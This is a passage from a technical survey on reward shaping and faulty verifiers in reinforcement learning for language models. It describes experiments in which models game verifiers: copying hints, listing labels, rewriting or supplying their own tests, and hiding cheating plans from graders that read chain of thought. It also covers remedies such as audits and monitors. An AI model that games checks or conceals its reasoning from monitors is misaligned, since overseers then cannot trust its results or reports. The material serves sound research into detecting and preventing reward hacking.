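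The developer should decide when to end the fade by watching the share of groups with at least one success. If that share falls while the shaping reward rises, the model is probably gaming the shaping reward, and waiting until the planned end could leave no successes to reinforce. It is safer to stop at once and return to an earlier checkpoint, as Hu and colleagues do, than to speed up the fade.

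The form of the fade should depend on the advantages that the shaping reward produces in tied groups, which the training program can log separately. If these advantages don't shrink with λ, the developer needs one of the remedies from the earlier section on normalisation, such as a hard switch-off. The developer could also keep λ fixed and apply the shaping reward to a shrinking share of the groups. If that share fell linearly to zero over 400 updates, a quarter of the groups would receive the reward with 100 updates left, and its average effect would fall linearly even among tied groups. None of the studies above tried this.

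After the weight reaches zero, training should continue long enough to show which learned behaviors last without the shaping reward. Sahoo's schedule leaves 50 updates for this, while Huang and colleagues' schedule leaves none. If the verifier reward holds steady but the model follows the format less often, the verifier doesn't require the format, and the developer has to decide whether to keep rewarding it or make the verifier stricter.

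Most of the signals above depend on the verifier, so they won't show when the model is gaming it. The developer also needs a measure that the schedule doesn't use, such as hidden tests or human review of a sample of answers.

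## Experiments and theory on training against a faulty verifier

A verifier that accepts wrong answers gives them the same reward as correct ones. Methods that keep the model optimizing the verifier's reward cannot fix this, because that reward is itself wrong. An added reward could help if it made the total reward higher for correct answers than for wrong ones that also pass. Theory and experiments both suggest that this can work, but only when the added reward adds information about correctness that the verifier lacks.

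### When accepted errors spread

Moya and colleagues sort answers into three groups. Correct answers solve the task and pass the verifier, accepted errors pass the verifier without solving the task, and rejected answers are all the rest. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and never changes. They also treat training as a smooth climb up the expected reward, without sampling noise.

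Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The expected reward is p regardless of q, so training raises p. But q can still change, because all answers depend on the same parameters, and an update that makes one kind of answer more likely also affects the others.

For each group, let s be the gradient of the log of its probability, which is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that group more likely. With C for correct answers, E for accepted errors and R for rejected answers, the share of errors grows if and only if

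(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. The direction s_C − s_R favours correct answers over rejected ones, as a developer wants. Leakage is positive if moving in that direction also favours accepted errors over correct answers, and negative if it does the opposite. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It pushes training towards accepted errors in proportion to q, their share of the rewarded answers.

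One of their simulations is simple enough to work out by hand. Each answer has a few numerical features, and the model learns a weight for each. Only two features matter on average. Their mean values are (1, −1) for correct answers, (1, 1) for accepted errors and (0, −0.5) for rejected answers. At the start of training, s_E − s_C is (0, 2) and s_C − s_R is (1, −0.5). Leakage is 0 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = −1 and hack bias is 4q, so the share of errors grows if it starts above 0.25.

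| Initial share of errors, q | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Probability of a correct answer during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Falls |

With q at 0.3, acceptance initially rises fast enough to make correct answers more common, even though errors increase faster. The hack bias grows with q, and eventually correct answers become less common. A developer who checked correctness only early in the run would miss this decline.

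Leakage also depends on the rejected answers. With q still at 0.3, changing their second feature from −0.5 to −1.5 makes leakage +1, and correctness starts to fall almost immediately. Changing it to +0.5 makes leakage −3, and correctness rises throughout. Training pushes the model away from rejected answers, so if they look like genuine attempts at the task, it pushes the model away from those too. Most rejected answers to hard problems probably are genuine attempts, which is a reason to expect more gaming on those problems.

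### A model that learned to copy a hint

Moya and colleagues then tested a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on an artificial task. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule that replaces each digit with two digits, so the correct answer has twelve. The verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a twelve-digit hint with at least one mistake in the first ten digits and the last two correct, so copying the hint earns the full reward.

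Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mix of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with 16 sampled answers in each. On test prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern, as did five more with a different mix of examples.

The set-up makes gaming the verifier very easy. Before the first update, the model could already copy the hint, and 56% of its accepted answers were wrong. The rejected examples were correct solutions with the last digit changed, so training against answers like them may also have discouraged the model from working through the digits. The experiment is good evidence that the collapse can happen quickly under ordinary GRPO, but it doesn't show how common such collapses are.

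### Listed labels and rewritten tests

Other experiments used less contrived loopholes. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied the inductive-reasoning case from the first section, in which a verifier that checks only the labels accepts a list of labels in place of a rule. The examples are trains labelled eastbound or westbound, and a real rule might be "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

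Helff and colleagues detected these lists by renaming every train and car while keeping their colours and other properties the same, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had RLVR training, produced such shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which they class as models without it, produced none. Some of the shortcuts looked like rules but only listed the names of particular cars. GPT-5-mini produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 shortcuts came from the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 from the ten harder ones.

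These model families differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison can't establish the cause. In a controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a base model with Olmo 3's RLVR procedure, changing only the verifier. A gap between the two measures of success opened midway through training and kept widening with the label check, but stayed near zero with the renaming check. The loophole caused the gaming, and closing it was enough to prevent it, without any shaping reward.

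In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment where the model can exploit a loophole but the true result is easy to compute. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it writes both a solution file and the file that tests it, so it can solve the problem, change the target or rewrite the test. Khalifa and colleagues trained the model on the test result and a basic format reward, and measured true correctness separately.

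*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of training with an imperfect verifier: either RLVR is robust to wrongly accepted answers and any gaming comes from the original model, or RLVR amplifies the gaming. *Countdown-Code* contains evidence for both. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with GRPO, and six never learned to exploit the loophole and got better at the actual task. They also took models that had not learned the exploit and, before GRPO, trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then cheated in over 96% of answers in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1-8B still almost never did.

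The models barely cheated when GRPO began, so the hack bias was close to zero, and in the smooth model only positive leakage could have started the growth. The way GRPO computes advantages is another likely reason for the growth. The stronger model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and a model that picked up this habit would cheat mostly on problems it otherwise fails. If one cheat is accepted and the other seven attempts in a group of eight fail, the cheat gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible for a group of that size.

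### What the verifier's feedback cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to detect this from the training log alone, even if the log records every prompt, answer, reward, probability and gradient.

Suppose the verifier accepts two answers to a prompt, A and B, but only one is correct. The verifier rewards both answers whichever one is correct, so training proceeds identically and produces the same log in either case. Any method that labels answers from the log alone must give A the same label in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them. Knowing that the verifier has accepted a wrong answer doesn't help, because that is true in both cases.

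The same argument rules out a guaranteed remedy. Moya and colleagues ask for selective control, which means making accepted errors less likely without making correct answers less likely. A correction based on the log changes the model in the same way in both worlds. If it makes B less likely and A no less likely, it succeeds in the first world, but in the second it makes the correct answer less likely and the accepted error no less likely. More samples from the same verifier don't help, and neither does randomness in the correction.

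The same limit applies to penalising drift from the starting model. If K is the KL divergence from the starting model, the probability of a wrong answer that the verifier accepts can change by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 limits the change to ten percentage points, but 0.02 is very little drift for a whole answer. The penalty limits decreases in this probability as well as increases, so if the starting model already exploits the verifier's errors, the penalty helps to preserve that behaviour.

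The proof implies that a shaping reward for the model's own confidence can't guarantee selective control, because it uses nothing outside the log. A step reward based on sampled continuations can't guarantee it either, because the same faulty verifier judges the continuations. Either reward may still happen to help on a particular task.

The proof no longer applies when the developer uses knowledge of the task to add new information to the reward. For example, a developer who knows that a program containing only the expected outputs is not a solution can rule out the world in which it is correct, and can add this information by penalising such programs. A process reward model trained on human judgements can also add information, although it makes mistakes of its own. Potential-based shaping would remove this benefit, as an earlier section explained.

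A shaping reward adds its own term to the growth condition, and this term counters the growth of accepted errors if raising the shaping reward makes correct answers more likely relative to them. Under GRPO, even a small difference in shaping reward can matter. Suppose the verifier accepts all four answers in a group, but only two are correct. If the shaping reward gives the correct answers 0.01 more, they get advantages of +1 and the errors get −1. If it gives the errors 0.01 more, as a bonus for short programs might, the signs reverse.

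Once annealing brings the shaping reward's weight to zero, correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepts again receive the same reward, and the growth condition alone determines which of them spreads. Annealing makes sense for a shaping reward that helps the model learn a skill the verifier's reward will then maintain, but one that compensates for a fault in the verifier should probably stay as long as the fault remains.

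### Audits that add what the verifier lacks

The most direct way to learn whether accepted answers are correct is to check some of them properly, and Moya and colleagues call each such check an audit. Their simplest correction subtracts from each update a multiple of the direction that makes the errors found by audits more likely. In theory, this is the same as adding a shaping reward that deducts a fixed amount for every accepted answer that an audit finds wrong.

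Because all answers share parameters, suppressing wrong answers that the verifier accepts can also suppress correct ones. The projected audit correction therefore leaves out the part that would change the acceptance rate. With that rate unchanged, any probability the correction takes from accepted wrong answers goes to correct ones. Accepted wrong answers become less common if the correction is stronger than the verifier's push towards them.

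The next table shows the results on the hint-copying task, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct answers (%) | Accepted errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | none | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with simple correction | all | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| GRPO with simple correction | a quarter | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| GRPO with projected correction | all | 97.2 | 1.7 |
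| GRPO with projected correction | a quarter | 95.2 | 4.4 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run instead of 293 and lowered correctness by only two points. The simple correction ended slightly ahead of the projected version, so the projection does not explain the improvement. The projected version learned faster, though, reaching 85.0% correctness after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simple correction.

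In these runs, the correction was always at least as large as GRPO's own update, so the experiment provides little evidence about smaller corrections. The audits were also error-free and chosen at random, so any accepted answer could be checked. If audits never cover some type of error, the correction is not guaranteed to reduce it.

### Spending a limited number of audits

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a developer should use a stronger verifier that is too expensive to run on every answer. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems and Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown-Code. In the LeetCode environment, a model can pass by supplying its own test function, which the grader runs. The runs lasted 40 updates and started from models that already gamed the verifier in about a quarter of their answers.

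When an audit finds that the verifier accepted a wrong program, that program needs a new reward. On LeetCode, an accepted program earns 3.5 and a program that compiles but fails earns 0.5. Li and colleagues give the wrongly accepted program −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. Suppose a group contains one such program and three ordinary failures. Before the audit, the wrongly accepted program's advantage is +1.73. Lowering its reward to 0.5 would give all four programs the same reward, so the error would be neither reinforced nor discouraged. With a reward of −2.5, its advantage is −1.73, and each of the other programs gets +0.58.

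They compared rewards of 0.5 and −2.5 for caught errors while auditing eight groups per update, chosen by the same rule, and left the loophole open. In the last ten updates, 46.4% of answers gamed the verifier with the 0.5 reward, compared with 0.04% with −2.5. This comparison used one run for each reward, but they also compared the rewards while checking every accepted answer. Training with 0.5 is then the same as replacing the faulty verifier with the strong one. Gaming remained at 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three runs with 0.5, while the −2.5 penalty eliminated it. A better verifier might eventually have eliminated gaming too, but a penalty below the reward for ordinary failure worked much faster on a model that had already learned to cheat.

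The size of the penalty mattered less, as might be expected since weights cancel in normalised groups. Gaming also disappeared in one run with a reward of −0.25 instead of −2.5.

The choice of answers to audit made as much difference as the penalty. In a group of 16, a wrong answer has an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only one accepted, but only +0.58 if it is one of twelve. Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those with the fewest accepted answers, until the budget runs out. The table shows how often models gamed the verifier in the last ten updates. Paired values come from two runs, and each range covers three.

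| Environment | Accepted answers audited | Order of audits | Gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | none | none | 53.4 |
| LeetCode | 33% | random answers | 45.6–55.8 |
| LeetCode | 33% | random groups | 36.3–51.7 |
| LeetCode | 33% | fewest accepted first | near 0 |
| LeetCode | 20% | fewest accepted first | 0.12, 0.27 |
| LeetCode | 10% | fewest accepted first | 40.2, 45.0 |
| Countdown-Code | 28% | random groups | 50.1 |
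| Countdown-Code | 28% | fewest accepted first | 0.08 |

The audits began to outweigh the reinforcement of uncaught errors when they covered somewhere between 10% and 20% of accepted answers. At an audit rate of 10%, even a much heavier penalty of −11.5 was not enough. Gaming fell to 2.0% around the middle of that run but rose to 10.2% by the end, and when Li and colleagues continued training, it reached 44.9% within ten updates. A shorter experiment could easily have made the heavier penalty look successful.

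Random audits of a quarter of accepted answers worked for Moya and colleagues, while random audits of a third failed for Li and colleagues, probably because the two groups' corrections differed in strength. At the one-quarter audit rate, Moya and colleagues weighted each caught error by four to account for the errors they missed, and scaled the result to at least the size of GRPO's update. When Li and colleagues scaled up their random corrections in a similar way, gaming fell sharply. On Countdown-Code, however, the models then solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer held-out problems than models trained with the fewest-accepted-first rule, apparently because rare, large corrections made the updates noisy. Models trained with every accepted answer checked scored within about two points of those trained with that rule, which needed only 28% as many checks.

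All of this assumes that the stronger verifier is reliable. If it has its own loophole, the same penalties would push the model towards that loophole.

### Other rewards added against an open loophole

Few experiments vary an added reward while leaving the verifier's loophole unchanged. Li and colleagues did this most clearly, using penalties. Tarek and Beheshti also did it, with penalties for skipped reasoning, but they used the same detectors to set the penalties and to measure the gaming.

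*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses Countdown-Code to test a reward learned from human demonstrations. The reward is adversarial, which usually means that a second network learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's answers, and the model gets a higher reward when the network can't. A model trained on the faulty verifier alone quickly learned to game the test. With the learned reward added, the model gamed the test very little and solved nearly as many problems as one trained on true correctness, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. The other 90% apparently contained enough information about proper solutions. The paper cautions that the method won't always prevent reward hacking, because it relies on demonstrations of desirable behaviour.

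Instruction following has a similar problem, because a program can check a word count but not whether the text is good. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that earlier work added either a reward model trained on preferences or a language model's judgement of whether the answer met the instruction's intent. Both require running another model throughout training.

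Penalizing a model when a monitor flags suspected reward hacking can suppress the hacking, but Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that it can also teach the model to avoid detection.

In all these cases, the added reward targets the gaming itself or supplies a separate judgement of the answer. Nobody seems to have tested ordinary shaping rewards in this way. An experiment could use Countdown-Code with an editable test file and compare rewards for format, length and sound steps at several weights, some held constant and some reduced during training. There is almost no direct evidence that ordinary shaping reduces gaming of the verifier, and the evidence that it increases gaming is little more than the disappearing boxes in Singh and colleagues' early runs.

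### Remedies that add no reward

A developer can also look for the loopholes before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests the verifier by fuzzing, a standard software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs to find its faults. This can reveal, for example, that a code verifier runs only the visible tests or accepts printed output as proof of success.

Gradient regularisation leaves both the verifier and the reward alone and changes how the model climbs. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise

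J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected reward, ∇J its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and γ the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training away from places where a small change in the model would change the reward a lot. In practice, they estimate its effect by computing the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once a tiny step away.

The argument is that sharp peaks in the reward are often mistakes. Suppose a language model acting as judge gives full marks to a wrong answer with a certain layout and no marks to a nearly identical answer without it. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, the judge must be wrong about at least one of them. A model that settles where the reward changes more gradually should encounter fewer of these mistakes.

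Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on grade-school mathematics with a slightly larger model as the judge. Without the penalty, the gradient grew sharply as the model began to fool the judge, and true accuracy collapsed. With the penalty, accuracy kept improving. They also report that gradient regularisation worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments, and that it stopped models from focusing too much on format when a rule-based reward covered both format and correctness. Gradient regularisation may therefore also help prevent gaming of a shaping reward.

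Their theory assumes that answers vary continuously, which text doesn't, and they point out that the theory doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. A verifier program may well have such regions. For instance, the check on the last two digits accepts every answer with the right ending, even if the rest is wrong. If a verifier accepts everything, the gradient is zero everywhere and the penalty has no effect.

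Moya and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with equal numbers of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. They recorded how often training made errors less likely without making correct answers less likely. They then swapped the labels on the correct answers and the accepted errors and evaluated the same runs again.

| Strength of the penalty, γ | Selective control, original labels (% of the time) | Selective control, exchanged labels (% of the time) |
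|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | over 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | under 25 | 0 |

Changing γ changed which accepted answers lost probability, but a developer with only the verifier's feedback could not tell which setting removed the errors and which removed the correct answers.

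## What developers report from large training runs

Comparing two reward designs takes far more compute with a large model than with a small one. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 processors for about 198 hours, so repeating the run without one of its rewards would have taken about another 100,000 processor-hours. Developers of large models therefore tend to describe the rewards they chose and the failures they noticed, and report few controlled comparisons.

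DeepSeek-AI and the developers of the Kimi models each published an early recipe in January 2025. Newer models have replaced theirs, but both groups gave reasons for their choices, and a later project tried Kimi's length penalty and reported the results.

### DeepSeek's added rewards

The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward based solely on correct final answers, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero also received an equally weighted format reward for using the required tags. If each reward is 0 or 1, a correct answer without the tags earns as much as a wrong answer with them. In a group of four with total rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the two answers with a reward of 1 get an advantage of zero, so training doesn't reinforce the correct one. This probably stopped happening early in training, because the prompt asked for the tags and the format reward doesn't affect advantages once every answer in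 a group earns it.

DeepSeek-AI also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for rejecting them:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A trained scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the whole process.

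DeepSeek-AI still found these models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search. It gave no figures for its failed attempts and cautioned that the failures don't prove the method can't work. "Inevitably" is probably too strong, because Agrawal and colleagues used step scores only where every answer failed and saw no collapse. Their models were small, though.

DeepSeek-AI tested only one of its added rewards, the language-consistency reward, by training with and without it. The test used a model with 7 billion parameters, while the full model has 671 billion. Without the reward, the small model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, language use stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek-AI plotted these results but didn't state the size of the drop in coding scores, which may have been larger or smaller in the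 full model. It kept the reward because people find the reasoning easier to read, a benefit that the verifier doesn't measure.

DeepSeek-AI had more trouble with a reward model trained on preferences. For general requests such as writing, it used a helpfulness score from a model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. The preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths so that the model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. DeepSeek-AI still saw the helpfulness score rise while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. The final recipe used rule-based rewards for programming problems and the helpfulness score only for general requests. If the run with reward hacking divided rewards the same way, the damage to programming performance spread through the parameters that all tasks share.

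In response, DeepSeek-AI scheduled the last stage of training, which ran for 1,700 steps, to use preference-based rewards only in the final 400. This is the reverse of annealing because the least reliable reward comes last. Training stops before the model has much time to exploit it.

### Kimi's length penalty

The Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) also uses no process reward model, but gives a different argument against scoring steps. Suppose a model makes a mistake halfway through a solution, notices it and recovers. An accurate step score would penalise the mistake because it lowered the chance of success. A reward for the final answer reinforces the whole attempt, so the model can learn to try something, see that it fails and try again. The Kimi Team offers this only as a hypothesis. An accurate step score would also reward the recovery, so the model might still learn to recover, but it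 would make fewer mistakes to practise on.

The Kimi Team did add a reward for length. Answers grew much longer during training, which improved performance but made both training and use expensive. For an answer of length L, in a group whose shortest and longest answers have lengths Lₘᵢₙ and Lₘₐₓ, the length score is

0.5 − (L − Lₘᵢₙ) / (Lₘₐₓ − Lₘᵢₙ)

A correct answer receives this score as it is. A wrong answer receives it only if it is negative, and otherwise gets 0. For a group of four answers:

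| Length in tokens | Length reward if correct | Length reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 2,000 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The program multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the verifier reward. The length reward is partially gated, since a short wrong answer gains nothing from it. As long as the weight is below 2, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one, because the longest correct answer loses at most half the weight.

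Kimi's algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so halving the length reward's weight halves its effect, even in a tied group. However, the length reward is itself normalised within the group. Two correct answers of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens receive +0.5 and −0.5, the same as answers of 1,000 and 5,000 tokens would.

In the Kimi Team's preliminary experiments, the penalty seemed to slow early training. The schedule the team gives as a remedy is a single switch from no penalty to a constant one, though the team calls it a gradual warm-up. The penalty then stays on for the rest of training, so the model doesn't finish training on the verifier reward alone. The team doesn't report the penalty's weight or when the switch happens, so other developers can't copy the schedule exactly.

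*Kevin* (2025) reports a run in which Kimi's length penalty worked badly. The run trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write CUDA kernels, which are programs for graphics processors. After ten training steps the model no longer wrote out its reasoning, and the training reward collapsed too.

The penalty may have caused the same self-reinforcing collapse as in Wang's household agents. In groups where every answer failed, the penalty would have pushed the model away from long reasoning, which the task probably needed. The model collapsed quickly, which suggests that the penalty was active from the start or very soon after. A long delay might have let the model learn the task first.

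*Kevin* describes a penalty that destroyed useful reasoning. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes a run without a penalty in which the model's reasoning stayed about the same length while the answers that followed it grew rapidly. The researchers interpreted this as reward hacking. With a length penalty they designed, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers stayed shorter than without it. The evidence consists of length curves, and longer answers are a sign of hacking only if they earn more reward without being better.

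Whether a length penalty reduces reward hacking or causes it probably depends on the rest of the reward. If a scorer overrates long answers, the penalty offsets the error. If the verifier rejects nearly everything, the penalty has little to offset and can become the main training signal.

### Recipes that change several things at once

The next table compares the two recipes.

| Model and stage | Verifier | Added rewards | Weight and schedule | Gaming reported |
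|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Answer matching, code tests | Format | Same weight as correctness | None described |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | Answer matching, code tests | Language consistency | Added directly to the reward | None described |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | Answer matching, code tests | Format, language consistency, helpfulness, safety | Preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | Helpfulness score rose while programming got worse |
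| Kimi k1.5 | Answer matching, partly by a trained model, and code tests | Length | Weight not given; zero at first, then constant | Right answers from wrong reasoning |

Reports like these can show that a failure happens in a developer's own training. For example, readers can see without a comparison run that the helpfulness score and the programming results moved in opposite directions. These reports are much weaker evidence that a particular reward caused or prevented a failure, as DeepSeek's intermediate versions illustrate. AlpacaEval tests models on general requests, with a language model as the judge.

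| Version | How DeepSeek-AI produced it | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model, thousands of worked examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Base model, about 800,000 examples, many written by Dev2 | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 |
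| R1 | Dev3, reinforcement learning with all the added rewards | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

Dev2, which was trained with the language reward, scored four points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, which was trained without it. But Dev2 started from a version that scored only 59.0%, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about the language reward's effect.

The last row has the same problem. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the stage that included the helpfulness score, even though too much of that score had earlier coincided with worse programming. Using the score for only 400 steps may have prevented a decline. The rule-based rewards, which ran for all 1,700 steps, may also have outweighed the helpfulness score, or the 800,000 examples may have made the model less susceptible to its effects. To tell these explanations apart, DeepSeek-AI would have needed a run that differed only in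 using the helpfulness score throughout.

The effect of each component may be even harder to isolate in later recipes. *Kimi K2*, the report on a trillion-parameter model, describes a joint reinforcement-learning stage in which the model learns from both real and synthetic environments, so a change in one environment's reward can affect behaviour in all the others.

### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

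Developers also have to decide which parts of a model's output a reward may depend on. On 29 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, one guideline is that automated graders should not have access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers.

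An invented example shows what pressure this avoids. Four attempts at a programming task include two honest failures, which earn 0, and two programs that exploit a flaw in the tests, which earn 1. The flaw is subtle enough that a grader can't spot the exploit in the code. One of the two cheating attempts states the plan in its reasoning and the other doesn't. A grader that reads the reasoning deducts 1.5 when it finds such a plan. The GRPO advantages are:

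| Attempt | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader doesn't read it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and states the plan | −1.15 | +1.00 |
| Cheats without stating it | +1.61 | +1.00 |
| Each honest failure | −0.23 | −1.00 |

When the grader reads the model's reasoning, training discourages cheating that the reasoning mentions and reinforces unmentioned cheating more strongly than before. Wong and colleagues saw this kind of effect from a monitor's penalties. When the grader can't read the reasoning, training reinforces both kinds of cheating equally, and hiding its plans earns the model no extra reward.

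The rule's drawback, shown in the right-hand column, is that training now reinforces the open cheat as well, because the developer has given up a penalty that would have caught it. In return, a monitor outside the reward can still find the plan, but the rule works only if somebody acts on what the monitor finds, for example by repairing the tests.

To address that gap, OpenAI's other guidelines recommend using AI agents and human reviewers to clean the training data, and adjusting graders so that models lose reward for trying to exploit the environment. Under the rule on reasoning, those graders must detect exploits from the model's actions or finished work.

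The Kimi Team had already used a simple form of such cleaning. It removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, because a model can reach an accepted answer through faulty reasoning. It also had a model guess the answers to other questions without reasoning, and removed any that the model got right within eight attempts. This test would remove 90% of questions that the model guesses correctly a quarter of the time, and 8% of those it guesses correctly 1% of the time. The filtering reduces gaming of the verifier without adding a reward, but it probably also removes some easy questions that the model can legitimately answer without reasoning.

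Undetected reward hacks may affect more than the task being trained. Anthropic's study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) links reward hacking in production training to emergent misalignment, which is misbehaviour that spreads beyond what training rewarded. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) looked for the same link outside a company's production training. Their title, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, indicates that they found some emergent misalignment there too.

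DeepSeek-R1's training would have broken OpenAI's rule because its safety reward model scored the reasoning as well as the final summary. The model could therefore raise its safety score by not writing down harmful thoughts. The language-consistency reward also depended on the reasoning, but only on its language, so it gave the model little reason to hide a plan. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

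OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken the rule when some graders scored the chain of thought during the training of recent models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the mistake did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. That evidence is reassuring about the accidental grading, but a grader that targeted signs of cheating across a whole run could have a much stronger effect.

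Training can change a model's reasoning even when the reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains, because it reinforces everything the model wrote on the way to an accepted answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of current leading models doesn't seem to make misbehaviour meaningfully harder to predict from a model's reasoning, and that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A length penalty could therefore make monitoring harder, even if accuracy didn't fall and no grader read the reasoning.

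OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment. Developers can run that evaluation with and without a given shaping reward to measure whether the reward makes cheating harder to detect. Neither the verifier reward nor the shaping reward can measure this.
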